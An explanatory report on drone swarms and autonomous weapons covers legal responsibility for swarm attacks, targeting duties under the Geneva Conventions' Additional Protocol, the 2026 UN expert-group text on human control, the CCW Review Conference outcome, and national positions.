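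Both studies treated military swarms as a future technology, and Verbruggen thought they were still a few decades away. By 2024, Ukrainian units were using small swarms in combat. One expert interviewed for the 2020 study thought people were still a long way from being able to work intuitively with close to 250 robots. A year later, OFFSET commanders directed more than 100 real and simulated vehicles, although they did not have to decide whether to attack real people.

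Engineers have also become better at designing software that makes a swarm behave as they want. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (Kegeleirs and Birattari, 2025) reports many successful approaches, including partly automatic ones, in which a program searches for rules that produce the desired group behaviour. But these approaches do not show what else the same rules might produce in conditions the designers have not tried.

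Research on operators offers designers less help. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues reviewed 55 papers on how people work with swarms and found very little design guidance. They suggested meaningful human control as a possible foundation for such guidance. Armed forces thus began to use swarms without much of the knowledge that UNIDIR considered necessary. The swarms used in combat have mostly been small, and an operator with three drones can still look at every target. Verbruggen's warnings will matter more if swarms get larger while their crews stay the same size.

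### Who is responsible for a swarm's attack?

When an attack goes wrong, investigators have to find out who decided on it. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that the law still applies in full, because states remain responsible for unlawful acts and courts can convict individuals of war crimes. But responsibility depends on a human decision whose consequences someone could foresee, and the design of a swarm can make that decision hard to find. He describes three ways of combining the drones' individual decisions.

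In one arrangement, the group attacks only if every drone's own threshold for a target is met, which can prevent many errors. If each of three drones mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they run the same software and have a similar view, their errors will often coincide, and the figure could be close to 10%. Oktenli thinks responsibility is relatively easy to trace here because the record contains explicit human confirmations. This is true only if people give those confirmations, since agreement among the drones alone would be recorded only as software readings.

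Some large swarm operations succeed if enough drones reach their targets. Imagine that 20 drones attack an air base and the plan requires 12 hits. Twelve hit the base, three hit a nearby clinic and five are lost. The operation has achieved its aim, but nobody can tell from any single drone's record whether the operation was lawful. Many people contributed to the result, and perhaps none of them decided anything about the clinic.

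Alternatively, one drone leads and the others follow. The decision can then be traced to the leader, but an enemy who deceives the leader deceives the whole group. Responsibility depends on whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

Oktenli loosely connects all three patterns with the war in Ukraine. For example, he links the third with Russian long-range strikes, although Militarnyi found no public evidence that the drones in those attacks reorganise together. His more important point, which does not depend on these examples, is that engineers and commanders choose the rule for combining decisions before launch, and that choice determines where a person decides, if anyone does. If the design never required a human decision, investigators cannot find one afterwards. He therefore wants the lawyers who review new weapons to identify where the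 human judgement lies in each mode of operation.

He also wants swarms to keep records that nobody can alter. A good record would show whether the sensors agreed, the probability the software assigned to each identification and when each step took place, but not whether the sensors were right. If an enemy gradually distorted a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks, the record would still look orderly.

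A record of approvals also does not show whether the operator had a real chance to judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Verbruggen raises the same concern about swarms and asks whether it is just to hold operators accountable for weapons they struggle to control.

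The operator who approved 30 targets in two minutes would be in this position. The record would show 30 approvals under one name, which looks like a clear chain of responsibility, but the operator had time to judge only six targets. More detailed approval records could make the injustice worse unless they also show how long the operator had and what was on the screen.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracing offers a fairer way to assign responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to react in time to avoid an accident, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Likewise, responsibility for a hurried approval can lie with the commander who gave one operator 30 targets, or with the designers who let the operator approve them all with a single button.

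The operator may still share responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. An operator who knew from training that six targets were the limit, but accepted 30 without objecting, shares the responsibility. An operator who had never learned the software's error rate, or could not refuse the task, bears much less of it.

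## What states have agreed on human control of autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but governments on both sides of the treaty debate accept that international humanitarian law applies to them. In September 2026 a group of governmental experts adopted a non-binding text on human control of these weapons. In November states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument.

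### What the law requires before launch

Two articles of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions apply most directly to swarms. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state can use this review to reject a swarm that nobody could use lawfully, but not to approve a particular attack in advance.

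For each attack, Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. Rocket launchers may be lawful targets, for example, but a person or machine still has to check that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher.

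People can finish all four tasks before launch if they choose the target, but not if the weapon searches for its own targets, because nobody knows which objects it will find. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area looking for radar signals. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, store their signatures and set how close a match must be. The Harpy detects a signal, compares it with the stored ones and picks the radar it attacks.

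Several drones in a swarm may share that last task. If a scout identifies a military lorry and a bomber arrives two minutes later, the bomber has to confirm that the lorry below it is the same one.

Before launching a swarm that chooses its own targets, a commander therefore has to be able to judge:

- whether every type of object on the swarm's target list is a lawful target in this situation
- how often the recognition software makes mistakes in such surroundings, and how certain it must be before a drone attacks
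- which civilians may enter the area before the mission ends
- whether the expected military advantage justifies the civilian harm that all the attacks together may cause
- whether anyone can still call off the attack if the facts change.

A level of certainty that makes a mistake unlikely for a single drone can make one likely across a swarm. If each drone attacks when its software estimates a 95% chance that the target is correct, and that estimate is accurate, 20 attacks will hit one wrong target on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The law does not require certainty. Sari cites the appeal judgment against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, in which the judges asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object. But a commander who launches this swarm should still expect a mistake.

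Lawyers disagree about when the legal judgement must be made. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Sari describes its position, treats the attack as starting when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its mission, will be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. If people had to make every legal assessment before activation, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

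He sees three ways for a weapon to comply after it is activated. It can return the decision to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the decision itself, but current software is widely thought to be unable to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever a strike might harm civilians or their property, which would rule out many attacks.

Breaking off an attack could fail in a swarm. Russia's V2U drones reportedly take over a target that the drone ahead has missed. If one drone turned away because it had detected civilians, the next might treat this as a miss and attack, so the reason for turning away has to reach the other drones too.

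### The text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026 because the delegates had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

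The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterises autonomous weapons and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

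#### Which swarms count as autonomous weapons?

According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day the group's understanding that the characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the people planning the attack have identified, from a class of targets within which the weapon itself selects, and only the second counts as autonomous selection.

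If an operator marks six vehicles on a road and the drones divide them among themselves, the operator has chosen the group of targets. If the order is instead to attack any armoured vehicle on that road, the swarm selects the targets. The difficult case is a seventh vehicle that joins the marked column. If the drones attack it too, they have chosen a target that no person identified.

A swarm that could choose its own targets, but whose operators always choose them, is harder to classify. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) classifies weapons by how people use them. The same missile is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular tank, and can be autonomous if the operator sends it to search an area. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that such a swarm would count as autonomous, but his exception for targets that people have identified suggests that it would not.

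The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, does not mention swarms. Neither do the chair's presentation and Human Rights Watch's account of the final text. The draft covers a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons", which could describe a swarm, but it does not specify whether fifty cooperating drones are one weapon system or fifty. If a commander limits each system to two attacks, the swarm may make two attacks under the first reading and a hundred under the second.

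#### Limits and control measures

The December draft also listed measures states should take to keep control. The table applies them to a swarm. The last row comes from 2026 drafts.

| Measure in the drafts | What it would mean for a swarm |
|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Without a limit on the number, fifty drones could make fifty attacks within the other limits |
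| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without a person | Drones could divide up the approved targets, but not add a new type of target or extend the area |
| Ensure timely deactivation, or build in self-destruction or shutdown | A timer in each drone could meet this even where a stop order reached only some of them |
| Keep the weapon within a set boundary and restrict it to military objects | A drone would have to give up a target that crossed the boundary |
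| Test the weapon realistically and train its operators | Crews would need to know how the group behaves after losing drones or radio contact |
| Reduce automation bias and provide understandable interfaces | A display would have to let operators question a proposed target, not only approve it |
| Make target selection adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Engineers would have to test how the drones choose targets together, as well as each drone's recognition |

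States weakened several of these measures during 2026. By July they had removed the restriction to military objects, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September debate, records that the chair's proposal no longer mentioned the number of attacks and that Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore the reference. Canada denied that states would have to apply all the measures together.

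According to Human Rights Watch, the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on such changes. Removing "design" matters particularly for swarms, because engineers decide how the drones coordinate long before a commander sees them.

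Removing the word "predictability" may matter less than its supporters feared. The December and July drafts prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under such a rule, a swarm would be unlawful if its commander could not foresee what kinds of objects it would attack, whether or not the text included the word. The final text still restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and it requires people to understand the expected effects. Singapore pointed out in the September debate that the law requires a reasonable forecast, not perfect prediction, so uncertainty about each drone's path would not make a swarm unlawful.

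The states also changed the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel said the old order could suggest that humans keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one. Türkiye said on the last day that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase. A commander could therefore satisfy the text through choices made before launch, if those choices keep the swarm's effects within the law. Bangladesh had warned that "indirect" control must not become merely remote or procedural.

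### The Review Conference and the vote in New York

The convention's parties held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, Khaama Press reports. The conference did not agree to these negotiations, but gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

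The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The same Anews explainer reports that procedural disputes kept the conference from formally reviewing how states had carried out the convention.

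Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention. By early September there were 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. The campaign counted more than 95 at the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal that all the others support.

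The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and 163 states backed it, according to the ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. Supporting a resolution commits a state to less than joining a treaty does, and the Assembly cannot oblige states to negotiate.

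Stop Killer Robots has named the Assembly as an alternative forum. States bypassed the convention in a similar way when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

### The argument over a binding treaty

Austria told the preparatory meeting for the conference that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. It wanted legal clarity and feared that different national interpretations would weaken existing law. Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in a war crime. Brazil's ambassador said the problem was that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

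Russia answered that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

In March 2026 the United States delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that existing law does not require human control and that a fixed standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Britain took a middle position, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It conceded that the law does not expressly require human control but called such control essential for complying with the law.

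Singapore objected to requiring people to keep influence throughout an operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring constant control, but a weak one against limits set before launch, which take no time during the attack. It also applies less to a swarm that spends 20 minutes looking for vehicles than to a ship under missile attack.

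The ICRC told the September meeting that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack. This does not require constant or direct control of the weapon. The ICRC's position is closer to the American and Israeli view than the dispute over wording suggests. The larger disagreement is about which weapons and targets to prohibit, and whether the rules should be binding.

The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which a weapon aimed at people would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before a weapon reaches them, as when a bus that carried troops in the morning is carrying only civilians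 by the time a drone strikes it.

Under these rules, a swarm could search for tanks within strict limits. The rules would prohibit the reported test near Bakhmut if it happened as the drone maker described, with drones finding and killing soldiers by themselves.

### National rules

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, last reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define those levels or prohibit autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the President ordered an update, which was due by about 3 September.

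The 2023 definition covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A United States submission to the UN explains that this includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A supervised swarm can therefore meet the definition.

The other large military powers have mostly stated positions at the UN that leave details open. Russia holds that each state should choose its own method of human control, and Israel counts design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon as ways to exercise human judgement. China has called for further rules within the convention, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China commits to human control rhetorically while leaving ample room for interpretation.

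Ukraine's reported ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack is stricter than any of these. Suppose a commander sends a swarm to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a certain area without further approval. The Ukrainian rule, as reported, would forbid this. The 2023 US directive could allow it if the commander had exercised appropriate judgement, and the ICRC's proposal could allow it within strict limits. If the swarm also attacked soldiers on foot, the ICRC's proposal would prohibit it, while under the US directive it would still depend on what was judged appropriate.
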